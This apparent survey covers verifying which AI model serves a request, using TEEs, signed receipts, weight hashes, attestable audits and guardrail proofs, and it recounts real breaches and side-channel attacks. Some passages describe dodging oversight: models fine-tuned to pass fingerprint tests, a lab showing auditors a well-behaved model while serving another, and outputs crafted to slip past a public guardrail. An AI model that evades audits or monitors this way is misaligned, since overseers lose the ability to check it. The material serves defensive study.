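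Mei and colleagues tested cases in which a substitute model answered a tenth of the requests. With 200 requests and less than 16 cents in fees, their method detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged ordinary honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers, the method missed it at least 93% of the time, even when it produced a quarter of the answers. Services that ran weights heavily quantised to 4 bits also passed when answers were short. The auditor needs the weights, so the method works only for models that anyone can download.

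*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that restriction by asking simple questions, such as which number the model would pick from a list, and comparing the spread of replies with that of the official service. Across 240 pairings of 16 models, five questions and 250 requests exposed most full swaps for less than five cents. A reseller could still recognise the questions and route them to the genuine model. An honest change of settings can also cause a false alarm, and *AgentProv* (2026) reports that text-based tests wrongly flag honest providers who add their own instructions to the prompt.

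A provider can also train the substitute model to pass fingerprint tests. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) cheaply fine-tuned weak models to imitate strong ones, and the fine-tuned models consistently passed representative tests.

These methods are useful against a careless reseller but much less so against the developer of a closed model, because that same developer would have to supply the genuine answers for comparison. They also work on batches of answers, whereas a doctor needs to know which model produced a particular diagnosis.

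### One answer, six links

An attestation report shows which program a machine loaded. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for tracing requests to AI services, points out that the report is only indirect evidence about a single request and its answer, unless the application links them to the report. The program inside the TEE can create that link by signing a *receipt* for each answer.

The TEE first needs a signing key that outsiders can recognise. The server makes a private key *s* and a public key *p*, and ties *p* to its attestation report as it did to obtain the key to the weights. *πCreds* (2026), a system in which a language model inside a TEE reads private documents and issues signed credentials, uses this method. Tinfoil, a company that sells inference inside TEEs, describes a similar step for its encryption keys in *How to verify*.

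Suppose that the hospital sends the record of a patient with a dangerously high potassium level:

1. The hospital checks the attestation report. The measurement matches the approved serving code, and the caller-supplied field matches *p*.
2. The serving code has hashed the weights *W* while loading them.
3. The record and the question, *X*, arrive with a nonce *n*. The code hashes *X* and the generation settings *G*, which include the temperature, the maximum length and any standing instructions to the model.
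4. The model writes its answer *Y*: "Potassium dangerously high. Treat now."
5. The code computes σ = Sign(*s*, H(*W*) ‖ H(*G*) ‖ H(*X*) ‖ H(*Y*) ‖ *n*) and returns the answer with the hashes and the signature.
6. The hospital hashes the question it sent and the answer it received, and compares both with the receipt. It checks that H(*W*) belongs to the model it bought, that H(*G*) belongs to the agreed settings, and that the signature verifies with *p*.

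Leaving out any one link gives somebody a way to cheat:

| Missing link | What a cheat could do |
|---|---|
| Approved serving code | The developer runs a server that writes the large model's hash on every receipt and answers from the small one |
| Hash of the weights | The approved server loads a smaller or quantised model, and every other check passes |
| Generation settings | A hidden instruction makes the genuine model recommend one company's drugs |
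| Input | Somebody delivers the answer to another patient's record, together with its genuine receipt |
| Output | Somebody changes "Treat now" to "No treatment needed" after the answer leaves the TEE, and the receipt still verifies |
| Signature by a key held in the TEE | Anyone can invent an answer and hash it, since hashing needs no secret |

The nonce stops a provider from saving money by returning an old answer to a repeated question.

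If the encrypted connection runs all the way into the TEE, the hospital's software will detect an answer altered in transit. But a gateway may decrypt and forward answers, and a court may read one in the patient's file years later. The log of an encrypted connection would not convince the court, because both ends hold the same keys and the hospital could have written the message itself. The signature is evidence for outsiders too, because only the TEE holds the signing key *s*.

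A receipt of this kind has two weaknesses. First, if an answer is a single word, such as "positive", anyone who sees its hash can hash likely words until one matches. Including a secret random number in the hash prevents this. Second, models choose their words partly at random, so a developer who wanted to show off a model could ask the same question ten times and publish only the best answer, with a valid receipt.

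*AIR v1* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a standard format for such receipts, with hashes of the model, the request and the response and a link to the attestation evidence. It covers one request to one model and leaves chains of models for later. A hospital system that searches medical guidelines, asks a model and then filters the reply would need more. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) splits the evidence into separate signed statements about the weights, the inputs and the inference. The inference statement refers to the other two and also covers the standing instructions.

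### Committing to the weights

The simplest way to prove which weights a server uses is to put them into the image that the processor measures at launch. One measurement then covers both the code and the model. This is practical for a small model, but for a large one the image is hundreds of gigabytes, and every new version of the model changes the measurement of the whole system. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a running enclave can need several times as much memory as its image takes up, so *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) loads the weights after the enclave has started.

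Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* explains that the launch measurement doesn't include weights that arrive after launch, so the measured code has to check them. Cai and colleagues have the serving program hash the weights as it loads them. The program must use the copy it hashed. If it hashed the file on the cloud company's disk and then read the file again to load it, the company could swap the file between the two reads.

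Tinfoil (2026) says its tool Modelwrap closes this gap with a tree of hashes. The tool divides the weights into small blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes together until one *root hash* remains. The tree resembles the integrity tree of early SGX processors but needs no counters, because running the model doesn't change the weights. The measured system is bound to a configuration file that contains the root hash. Whenever the server reads a block from disk, the kernel checks it against the root hash, so a swapped block fails the check even hours after startup.

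For a public model, the hospital can download the weights and compute the root hash itself. For a secret model, Cai and colleagues suggest checking that its name always comes with the same hash. This check would expose a later swap, but not a developer who had sold the small model under the large one's name from the start.

A careless hashing scheme can also let two different models share a hash. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns of schemes that don't specify how the weights fit together, perhaps because the developer wants to hide the model's architecture. Suppose a scheme hashes only the list 1, 2, 3, 4. A server could fill a 2×2 matrix with these weights by rows or by columns. Multiplying the matrix by the input (1, 0) gives (1, 3) if it was filled by rows and (1, 2) if by columns, so two models with the same hash behave differently.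 It is also a mistake to hash the weights only before quantising them, because the hash then doesn't cover the quantised version that runs.

Either way of committing to the weights can be combined with a signature on each response. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) request a new attestation report for every response and include the hash of the prompt and the answer in it. This took about 98 milliseconds on Nitro Enclaves. A server that generates its own signing key at start-up needs only one report and can sign every later receipt in software, which is much faster. But anyone who steals the key can forge receipts until the server restarts with a new one.

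Customers also have to collect and save the evidence. Phala tells users to compare the hashes in a receipt with the exact bytes they sent and received. If an answer arrives in pieces, the hash covers all of them in order. *TEE verification*, a guide from the reseller NanoGPT, warns that receipts from the provider RedPill had disappeared within a day. A hospital that keeps patient files for decades would therefore have to save the receipt, the attestation report and the certificates immediately.

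### Testing a secret model with secret questions

So far the hospital has been checking that it gets the model it bought. A regulator might want to know whether that model is safe. The developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to reveal the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues lets both keep their secrets:

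1. If necessary, a TEE first quantises the model and publishes a signed statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller copy.
2. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test program and questions, so that only a freshly started TEE can read them. The TEE runs the test in a sealed-off area and releases a single overall score. A signed statement in a public log ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
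3. When a customer uses the model, the TEE compares its hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signature that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The prototype shows that the protocol works, but it was slow and expensive to run. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, quantised to 4 bits, on Nitro Enclaves without a GPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an unprotected CPU and $0.12 on the GPU. At the paper's prices, the enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the unprotected CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

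The signed statement proves that the enclave's quantised copy came from the original model, but not that the two behave alike. The copy scored 51.4% on MMLU and the original 58.9%, although part of the gap may come from a difference in how much text each could take in. A safety score for one may therefore be a poor guide to the other.

A customer such as a hospital also sees only the hash of a secret test, so it must rely on the auditor, and on the regulator who approved the test, to judge whether the questions were worth asking. Because the prototype uses Nitro Enclaves, everyone also has to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' TEEs, so that each party can choose which evidence to believe. This makes the score harder to forge, but it also makes the weights easier to steal, because a thief would need to break only one of the TEEs.

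Some auditors want to look inside the model as well. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), Tinfoil proposes a "verifiable clean room", where the auditor can record or alter the model's internal activity but can take away only results both sides have agreed to release. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried this with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs. Confidential computing made the inspection 33% to 38% slower.

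Most of that overhead comes from the inspection tool, which prevents the software from sending commands to the GPU in prerecorded batches. Each separate command then incurs the delay that Asad and Grunseid measured. In one set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the inspection tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and protection. An auditor who accepts the slowdown from the tool would probably accept the further slowdown from protection.

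McCann-Sayles and Verma's claim that auditors know they are testing the correct weights holds only if the auditor has a hash to compare them with. A laboratory could bring a well-behaved version of the model to the clean room and serve another to the public. The third step of *Attestable Audits* closes this gap, but it requires the public service to run in a TEE as well.

### Proving that a filter ran

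A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may claim that a *guardrail*, a program that checks prompts and answers for harmful content, screens everything its users see. Jin and colleagues describe a way for users to check this claim. A public program that contains the guardrail starts inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The company then loads its private chatbot, which can reach the outside world only through the public program.

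In their tests, users' software detected a changed line in the guardrail in all 10 trials, and a changed byte in the report and an altered response in all 100 trials of each. These results confirm that hashes and signatures work as expected. The steps took 25% to 38% longer in the TEE, and the machine cost $0.192 per hour instead of $0.0104.

Jin and colleagues are careful to list what a user should not infer from the proof:

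- *That the answer is safe.* The guardrail they used for harmful content, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples.
- *That the developer is honest.* The guardrail is public, so a malicious developer can study it and craft answers that slip through. A financial news bot could carry a valid proof and still mislead its readers.
- *That the chatbot could not get round the guardrail.* A bug in the public program might let the unmeasured chatbot run its own commands inside the TEE.
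- *That outside services are trustworthy.* The program calls other companies' servers, and the user has to decide whether to believe them.

The last item matters most for model substitution. In the experiments, the chatbot used GPT-5.1 through an outside interface, and even Llama Guard ran on a provider reached through OpenRouter. The proof shows that the public program requested Llama Guard, but not which model replied, so the provider could still substitute another model. Running the guardrail's model inside the TEE would solve this, but would require a larger machine.

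### Evidence for regulators and treaties

The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment for testing AI systems before they reach the market. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) implements one with TDX and an H100. For each task given to an AI agent, KNOX creates a signed list of the actions the agent may take and the rules that apply, such as European or American privacy law. A monitor checks every action against the list, blocks violations and records its decisions in signed evidence that regulators in several countries can verify without seeing the weights. Attestation added less than 1% to the running time. But a language model decides whether an action complies with the law, and its signed verdict can still be wrong. The design also assumes that the agent's models come from trusted public sources, so it has not yet been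 tested with a developer who has something to hide.

Gloria Z considers the more ambitious case of an international agreement to restrict dangerous AI. The post comes from a fellowship run by the technical governance team of MIRI, an American institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and may not represent the institute's views. Gloria Z starts from the observation that no government will keep such an agreement if it suspects others of cheating. Companies would declare what their data centres do, and inspectors would need to know that the declarations are accurate and complete and that the declared work follows the rules.

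TEEs could help with the first two. The measured program could record each inference with hashes in place of the text, and refuse to answer until the prompt had passed a safety filter. An inspector would check the program and the attestation reports without reading anyone's conversations. Gloria Z therefore argues that preventing misuse does not require mass surveillance. Companies already build such systems to sell privacy, so governments could add their requirements to existing equipment.

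Showing that an operator has reported all of its computation is much harder. An attestation report describes one virtual machine, and the hypervisor can start a second one that is never attested. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 1% of this capacity were hidden, it would perform 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in a treaty proposed by MIRI, in 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. Inspectors would have to measure power use and network traffic, or randomly test what the GPUs hold in memory, and nobody has a settled design for combining these checks.

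A treaty would also face stronger opponents than a hospital does, because the government under inspection controls the building and may have enough influence over a chip maker to forge reports with the maker's signing keys. Gloria Z calls this dependence on chip makers the hardest part to accept. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to govern AI during use and finds none adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

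### What customers can use today

Attested inference is already in everyday products. Gloria Z lists designs from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil as in production. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the phone. These consumer systems are mainly meant to show that the company cannot read its users' data, and a hospital, for example, cannot rent them to run a model of its choice.

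Cohere has added a confidential tier to Model Vault, its service for companies that want a dedicated copy of a Cohere model. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the tier went live on 16 September at no extra charge, on Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere says every inference returns an attestation report, but according to Kerner, it was unclear whether the check happens for every request or only when the machine starts. Even a new report for each request would not prove which answer the model gave unless the report included a hash of that answer. Cohere also still had to publish the serving software for outsiders to inspect.

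Smaller companies offer more of the chain, mostly for models with public weights. Tinfoil commits to the weights, Phala issues receipts for individual responses, and NEAR AI returns signed attestation with each request and publishes the raw evidence.

Ansari found that four of the largest providers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, did not offer TEE-backed inference through their model interfaces. The paper dates from September 2026 but relies on the companies' documentation as of 22 May, so it would miss anything launched after that. It also leaves out Microsoft's Azure. Google and Amazon do rent out confidential machines, on which a customer can install an open model and build the chain of evidence itself.

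Ansari attributes the gap to the companies' product decisions and thinks they could comply within two or three years if a regulator demanded it. Performance measurements partly support this view. Cai and colleagues lost only 2.9% of throughput on a confidential H100 with 64 simultaneous requests, though their model had just 8 billion weights. The leading models need many GPUs at once, and Gloria Z lists their size as an unsolved problem. Until the large providers change their products, a hospital that wants one of their closed models can get a contract and test the answers, but it cannot get a TEE attestation showing which model produced them.

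## What can still go wrong when the hardware works as designed?

Suppose a provider's certificates, measurements and receipts all pass the hospital's checks, and nobody has tampered with the chips. The hospital then knows which program will read its records, but not what the program will do with them. A hash identifies a program but guarantees nothing about its behaviour, a point that *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) traces to a 2004 paper by Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble.

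An approved program may copy prompts to a log on the host, perhaps because somebody left a debugging option on. Kang notes that such a program can still return the correct answer, so the hospital would see nothing unusual. A program may also skip a check, for example by loading whatever weights it finds on the disk, or accept input from the host that it should have rejected.

Hostile input is an old problem for TEEs. Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues analysed the weaknesses that arise where an enclave exchanges data with untrusted code in *A Tale of Two Worlds*. Confidential virtual machines can receive hostile input too, even from their own disks. AMD recommends encrypting the whole disk, but Trail of Bits found flaws in confidential computing systems that do this with LUKS2, a Linux disk encryption format. Anyone with access to the disks, including the operator of a cloud machine, could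 extract confidential data and change what was stored.

### The WhatsApp audit

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them on its servers. AI features such as summaries of unread messages need the readable text. Meta therefore built Private Processing, which runs the AI model in virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP and on Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. Meta promised in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that nobody outside a conversation could read its messages, "not even Meta or WhatsApp".

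According to heise online's *Writing Help*, two outside audits commissioned by Meta found 49 vulnerabilities, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits spent twelve weeks on its review. Its summary, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), rates eight of the 28 issues as high severity, four as medium, four as low and twelve as informational. Some had little to do with TEEs, such as two medium-severity issues involving key changes that could have revealed which user had sent a request. Four others, which the firm explains in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), show how a TEE can fail while its hardware works.

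*Unmeasured environment variables.* Environment variables are named settings that a program reads when it starts. Meta's system loaded a file of them after the launch measurement. The variable LD_PRELOAD makes Linux load a chosen library before a program's own libraries, so the chosen library's functions replace the originals. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to load code that sent every message to a secret server. This would have broken the guarantee that only measured code handles messages, but the attestation report would still have been valid.

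Meta now restricts the characters allowed in environment variables and checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD. Trail of Bits' general rule is that a TEE must either measure everything it loads or treat it as hostile. Meta chose to treat the variables as hostile, which works only if its checks cover every dangerous setting.

*Unmeasured hardware tables.* An operating system learns which hardware it has from ACPI tables, and in a virtual machine the hypervisor can supply them. Meta's measurement left these tables out. A hostile hypervisor could have described a fake device that reads and writes any part of memory, and the virtual machine would have given the device access. This broke the guarantee that the host cannot reach protected memory. The processor's ownership checks would not have helped, because the virtual machine itself would have granted the access. Meta wrote its own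 bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, to verify signatures on the tables. Tampering with them now changes the measurement.

*A self-reported patch level.* AMD regularly repairs flaws in its SEV-SNP firmware, and the WhatsApp app checked that a server had the repairs. But it took the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware fills in itself. Suppose that version 20 is safe and a server runs version 5, from which an attacker can extract keys. Compromised firmware could put 20 in the report, so the app had no guarantee that a server was free of known flaws. The certificate for the firmware's signing key would still list version 5, because AMD signs that certificate and the firmware cannot forge it. The app now reads the version from the certificate and rejects anything below a minimum set in the app's source code.

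Meta's attestation report contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the user's phone, so the phone could not tell whether the report was fresh. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have kept its report and connection keys, then run a fake server anywhere for as long as they liked. Stolen keys for a single TLS connection normally expose only that connection. Meta responded by putting the random number that opens each TLS connection into the report, which makes an old report useless for a new connection. This does not stop the relay attacks that Sardar and colleagues later found. Trail of Bits recommends using a value derived from the whole handshake.

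Before launch, Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave the auditors a reason for each. Trail of Bits concludes that the issues "weren't fundamental flaws in the TEE model" but gaps in implementation and deployment, and it expects other TEE systems to have the same gaps.

This is fair, and engineers can close such gaps without waiting for new chips. But with a malicious library or a forged hardware table in place, the attestation report would still have passed every check on the user's phone. Users were protected because Meta paid for the audits and acted on them.

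### Six systems, nine kinds of failure

Kang's research group looked for similar gaps in the wider market in *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior* (2026), which audited six TEE-based systems for AI inference and found nine recurring classes of failure. Kang gives three examples in which verification could pass even though the service had not done what the user approved: the model did not match the approved one, nobody checked the generation settings, or nothing showed that the main processor and the GPU took part in the same inference.

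Signed receipts and paired device reports can close these gaps, but working products had left them open. The same mistakes turned up in several of the audited systems, which supports Trail of Bits' prediction.

The two audits mostly concern different kinds of cheating. WhatsApp's auditors worried about an insider or intruder reading messages. Kang's examples involve a provider that delivers less than it sold, which the customer's own verification software fails to detect. A hospital therefore needs somebody to examine both the program that handles its records and the program that checks the evidence.

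### Two breaches in November 2026

Phala runs only TEE-based inference, but Kang notes that an attacker could read requests there while the hardware worked as designed. According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), the three providers that OpenRouter dropped after the Dragos test were apparently Phala, AtlasCloud and GMICloud.

The attacker benefited from two failures outside the hardware. The breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the TEE was not protecting it. The attacker also had to get past Phala's outer defences, and Miller, citing the company's incident report, says they got in through its monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that production traffic at Phala was passing through software left in such a bypass mode.

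Phala had suffered another breach in June. According to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud management interface to change other customers' confidential virtual machines. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) adds that the attacker installed a script that ran before launch and may have read secrets after the machines decrypted them. Phala undid the changes and told affected customers to replace their machines and secrets.

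OpenRouter supplied most of Phala's traffic, 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, until 11 November. Miller points out that TEE providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the three providers it dropped. One case is too few to show that TEE providers are less safe than others, but it does show that a customer should not take the label "confidential" as evidence that the protection is switched on.

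A verifier might have caught the bypass if the measurement included the setting. But a customer who buys through an aggregator may never see an attestation report. Juraj Bednar suggests in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) that the customer instead verify one machine, which verifies the next and vouches for it, and so on to the model. Every machine in the chain then has to refuse a connection when the check fails.

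A TEE around the model does not protect requests at the point where they first reach the provider, unless the customer has encrypted them so that only the TEE can open them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that, in the largest breach Dragos found, the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before a model ran, so the thief was probably copying traffic where it first arrived.

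NEAR AI, another provider of private inference, was using a TEE, but the software inside it had a flaw. The company serves models with SGLang, an open-source program. SGLang's administrative function for updating a model's weights turns the data it receives into running code. Miller explains that a password is supposed to guard this function, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker got in through a second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, and ran malicious code on a server.

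According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have watched requests, including those in confidential mode, as the server processed them on 8 November. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users from another internal system and reached 18 customers' AI agents running outside any TEE. NEAR AI repaired all its servers and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. The company said that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE.

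### What reading the source code adds

The hospital needs somebody to examine a program's code to learn whether it misuses the hospital's records. NEAR AI publishes its code and configuration files, and outside reviewers came close to preventing the November attack. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of the company's software images since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked outside access to them. It missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy.

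Reviewers also missed a weakness at Venice, a reseller of private inference. Venice's customers encrypt a question so that only the TEE can read it, and include a public key for encrypting the answer. But Miller reports that this key is in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. An insider could replace the customer's key, *p*, with another key, *p′*. The TEE would then encrypt the diagnosis with *p′*, and the insider could read it, encrypt it again with *p* and pass it on without the hospital noticing. In four reviews since March, one of them by Miller, volunteers examined this code without finding the problem. A researcher who uses the name KTibow reported it in November.

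Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these companies use, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, which underlies both NEAR AI's and Phala's services. He knows of no private inference provider that offers a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) covering this software. Professional auditors also miss flaws, as the relay attack on WhatsApp's design showed, but they might have caught the missing password because they routinely test what happens when a component misbehaves. Trail of Bits says such tests would have caught many of the WhatsApp issues.

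*Exia* describes a defence that does not depend on finding every bug. A verifier compares everything written into the enclave with what it expects. An input that would have let an attacker take over the program causes a crash instead. Prototypes on SEV-SNP and on Penglai, a research TEE, lost little speed. But the verifier has to know the inputs in advance. This could suit a training run on fixed data, but not a public service, which cannot predict what its users will ask.

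### Connecting the source code to the measurement

A source audit is of little use if the provider runs a different program. A *reproducible build* lets anyone turn the reviewed source code into the same binary and compute the same measurement. This is hard because compilers often put the date or a folder name into their output, and a new version of one library changes the result. The developer has to hold all of these constant. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility was still difficult.

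A hospital could also overlook a limit of reproducibility. Imamura points out that a program may load a shared library from the machine it runs on. Somebody can replace that library without changing the program's binary, so the measurement has to cover the library separately.

A public log of approved measurements guards against a different trick, in which the provider gives most customers the reviewed program but runs a special version for one hospital for an hour. If the provider itself tells the hospital which measurement to expect, the check succeeds and nobody else learns of the special version. To prevent this, the hospital's software must reject any measurement that is not in the log. The provider would then have to log the special version, and the entry would stay public because the log is append-only, meaning that the provider can add entries but not remove or alter them. Apple's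 devices apply this rule to Private Cloud Compute, for which Apple logs every production build.

It helps if somebody other than the provider keeps the log. For WhatsApp, according to NCC Group (2025), the internet company Cloudflare keeps logs of the TEE images and of hashes of prompts (presumably Meta's standing instructions to the model). A log makes cheating visible but does not show whether what it records is secure, so an entry for NEAR AI's vulnerable configuration would have been accurate.

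An *attested build* helps when a developer cannot make a build reproducible or does not want to publish the source. Imamura credits the idea to Hugenroth and colleagues (2025). A compiler runs inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the hash of the source code to the measurement of the program it produced. Nobody has to repeat the build, but the hospital has to trust the TEE and the compiler inside it, since a malicious compiler could add a backdoor to harmless source code.

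### Auditing code that stays secret

Many developers regard their serving software as a trade secret, so a hospital has to take their word for what the measured program does. Since the 2000s, researchers have worked on *property-based attestation*, which aims to prove a property of a program's behaviour instead of its exact identity. In some early designs, a trusted third party certified the program. Imamura notes that the credential proves only that the third party signed it, not that anyone inspected the code.

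Imamura's proposal, called attestable audit, puts an automatic inspector inside a TEE. (Schnabl and colleagues' similarly named *Attestable Audits* tests a model's answers, while Imamura's design mainly examines code.) It works together with an attested build:

1. The developer sends its secret source code to the builder, which compiles it and signs a certificate. The certificate contains hashes of the source code and the build settings, and the measurement of the finished program.
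2. The developer sends the same source code to the auditor. This program may search for known mistakes, feed the code random inputs (*fuzzing*), have an AI model review it, or check a mathematical proof. It signs a certificate with the hashes, the rules of the audit and the verdict.
3. The hospital receives both certificates and asks the running server for an ordinary attestation report. It then compares the hashes.

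With hashes shortened to two characters, the hospital might see this:

| Evidence | Source code | Build settings | Program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's certificate | 7c | 19 | 3e | |
| Auditor's certificate | 7c | 19 | | No path from prompts to logs |
| Server's attestation report | | | 3e | |

The program on the server, 3e, was built from source code 7c, and the audit of 7c found no path from prompts to logs. If the developer had audited a harmless version and deployed another, the source hashes in the two certificates would differ. The hospital never sees the source code, but it must be able to inspect the builder and the auditor, so both programs must be public. Otherwise the hospital would have to trust whoever wrote them.

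The value of the verdict depends on the audit that produced it. A passing fuzzing result shows only that the program did not fail on the inputs tried. A developer could also run twenty audits and show only the one that went well, so Imamura advises customers to specify in advance which audits they require.

The certificates can be reused because they describe a finished computation and need no nonce. If somebody breaks the TEE that signed them, they can no longer be trusted, and the developer has to repeat the build and the audit on repaired hardware. Imamura wants a neutral party, such as a large cloud company, to host that TEE because somebody with physical access might be able to forge its reports.

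So far this is mostly a design. Imamura's prototype runs Bandit, a tool that looks for security problems in Python code, inside an SGX enclave and signs the result. This shows how to produce an audit certificate, but the prototype does not cover the hospital's side of the exchange and audits a script rather than an AI service. Imamura also sketches an audit of secret weights, which the prototype does not include. In that audit, a confidential GPU would measure how well a model resists *prompt injection*, instructions that an attacker hides in the model's input.

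### Proving what happens to a prompt

An audit samples a program's behaviour, while a formal proof covers every possible run within its assumptions. Kang's group published Confine in December 2026 to apply such proofs to zero data retention. It consists of two separate designs:

| Design | Software | Model | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verity | A service written with verification in mind | Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion weights | An answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns only through the encrypted channel of the client who asked |
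| Bastion | llama2.c, an existing inference program, unmodified | Any weights in the Llama-2-7B layout, with 7 billion weights | The program cannot create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private pipe |

Verity's main property rules out a leak that ordinary memory checks can miss. While a language model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results in a *key-value cache* to avoid repeating work. Suppose the server reuses this memory and reads a few entries left over from the previous patient. Every access is to valid memory, so nothing crashes, but one patient's record can affect another's answer. The proof has to show that whatever the memory held before makes no difference:

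answer(*X*, *W*, *m*₁) = answer(*X*, *W*, *m*₂)

Here *X* is the current request, *W* is the model, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are any two sets of leftover memory contents. Testers could try this for thousands of values of *m*, but only a proof covers all of them. Kang says Verity also verifies controls on how the service starts its worker processes and reuses private memory.

Bastion proves less about the answers but works on existing software. Its proof covers the compiled program that the processor runs, so a compiler bug cannot undermine it as it could a proof about source code. The proof also holds for any weights in the supported layout, so a hospital could retrain its copy of the model on medical texts without needing a new proof. But any program that reads from the private pipe could still keep a copy of the answers, so it would need its own proof or audit.

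The proofs cover much smaller models than the leading services run. GLM-5.1, the model that Pour Demain inspected in Tinfoil's clean room, has roughly 100 times as many weights as Bastion's model and more than 1,000 times as many as Verity's. The serving software is probably a greater obstacle than the number of weights, because Bastion's proof already holds for any weights. Large services use programs such as SGLang, which spread a model over many GPUs, handle many users at once and change often. A developer would have to prove all of this code safe and update the proof with each release.

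A hospital could use a proved program today for a modest task, such as sorting referral letters, if a small model does it well enough. The hospital would still have to check the attestation report before sending each letter, because the proof applies only to the approved program. At Phala, a proof about the model server would not have made up for a machine left in bypass mode.

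## What can be learned or forged through side channels and physical access?

Bastion's proof limits where a program can write its output, but a running program also leaves traces in how long it takes and which parts of the processor's cache it uses. The host can observe both because it shares that cache with the confidential virtual machine and decides when the virtual machine runs. An attacker can exploit these side channels without decrypting anything or changing the approved program.

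### Reading a key from memory accesses

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues) describes four ways for a malicious host to record which memory a TDX virtual machine uses. One abuses a function that lets the hypervisor block a page temporarily, for example to move it. The host blocks every page but one, and whenever the program touches a blocked page, the processor stops and reports that page to the host. Another method gives finer detail by timing the host's attempts to read protected addresses. Each attempt returns only a fixed value, but the time it takes reveals whether the 64-byte line at that address is in the cache, and so whether the program has used it recently.

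The researchers tested their methods on a version of AES that uses lookup tables. A table has 256 entries, and for each byte of the message the cipher's first step reads the entry numbered

message byte ⊕ key byte

A cache line holds 16 entries, so the host learns which group of 16 contains the entry, and this gives the first four bits of the entry's number. Suppose the message byte is 0011 1010 and the program uses line 9, which is 1001 in binary. The first four bits of the key byte are therefore 0011 ⊕ 1001 = 1010. Doing this for all 16 bytes gives 64 of the key's 128 bits, and the cipher's later steps reveal the rest. Modern software mostly avoids this leak by using the processor's built-in AES instructions, which need no tables.

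### What a language model gives away

A language model's *tokenizer* splits a prompt into tokens and looks up a number for each one in a table. This usually happens on the main processor, even when the model runs on a GPU. "Diabetes" and "fracture" lead to different parts of the table, so somebody who knows the tokenizer can work out the words from the cache lines that the lookups use. Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts from a single recording, and the recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. They used small virtual machines with one virtual processor and fixed the clock speed to reduce noise, so a busy server might leak less clearly.

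Noise may not protect the hospital much, because an attacker can use another language model to repair the text. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes such an attack on language models that run on a local machine, outside any TEE. The cache recording misses some tokens and includes others that never occurred. The researchers reconstructed the answer with models trained on text containing the same kinds of errors, then used the answer as context to reconstruct the prompt.

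An eavesdropper on the network can learn something about a language model's answer without access to the server, because TLS hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or collected traffic from 28 language models, with more than 21,000 queries for each, and trained classifiers to recognise sensitive topics. They named the attack Whisper Leak. A TEE around the model does not change this traffic, so the provider has to disguise it, for example by padding each packet with random data.

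### Who has to close a leak

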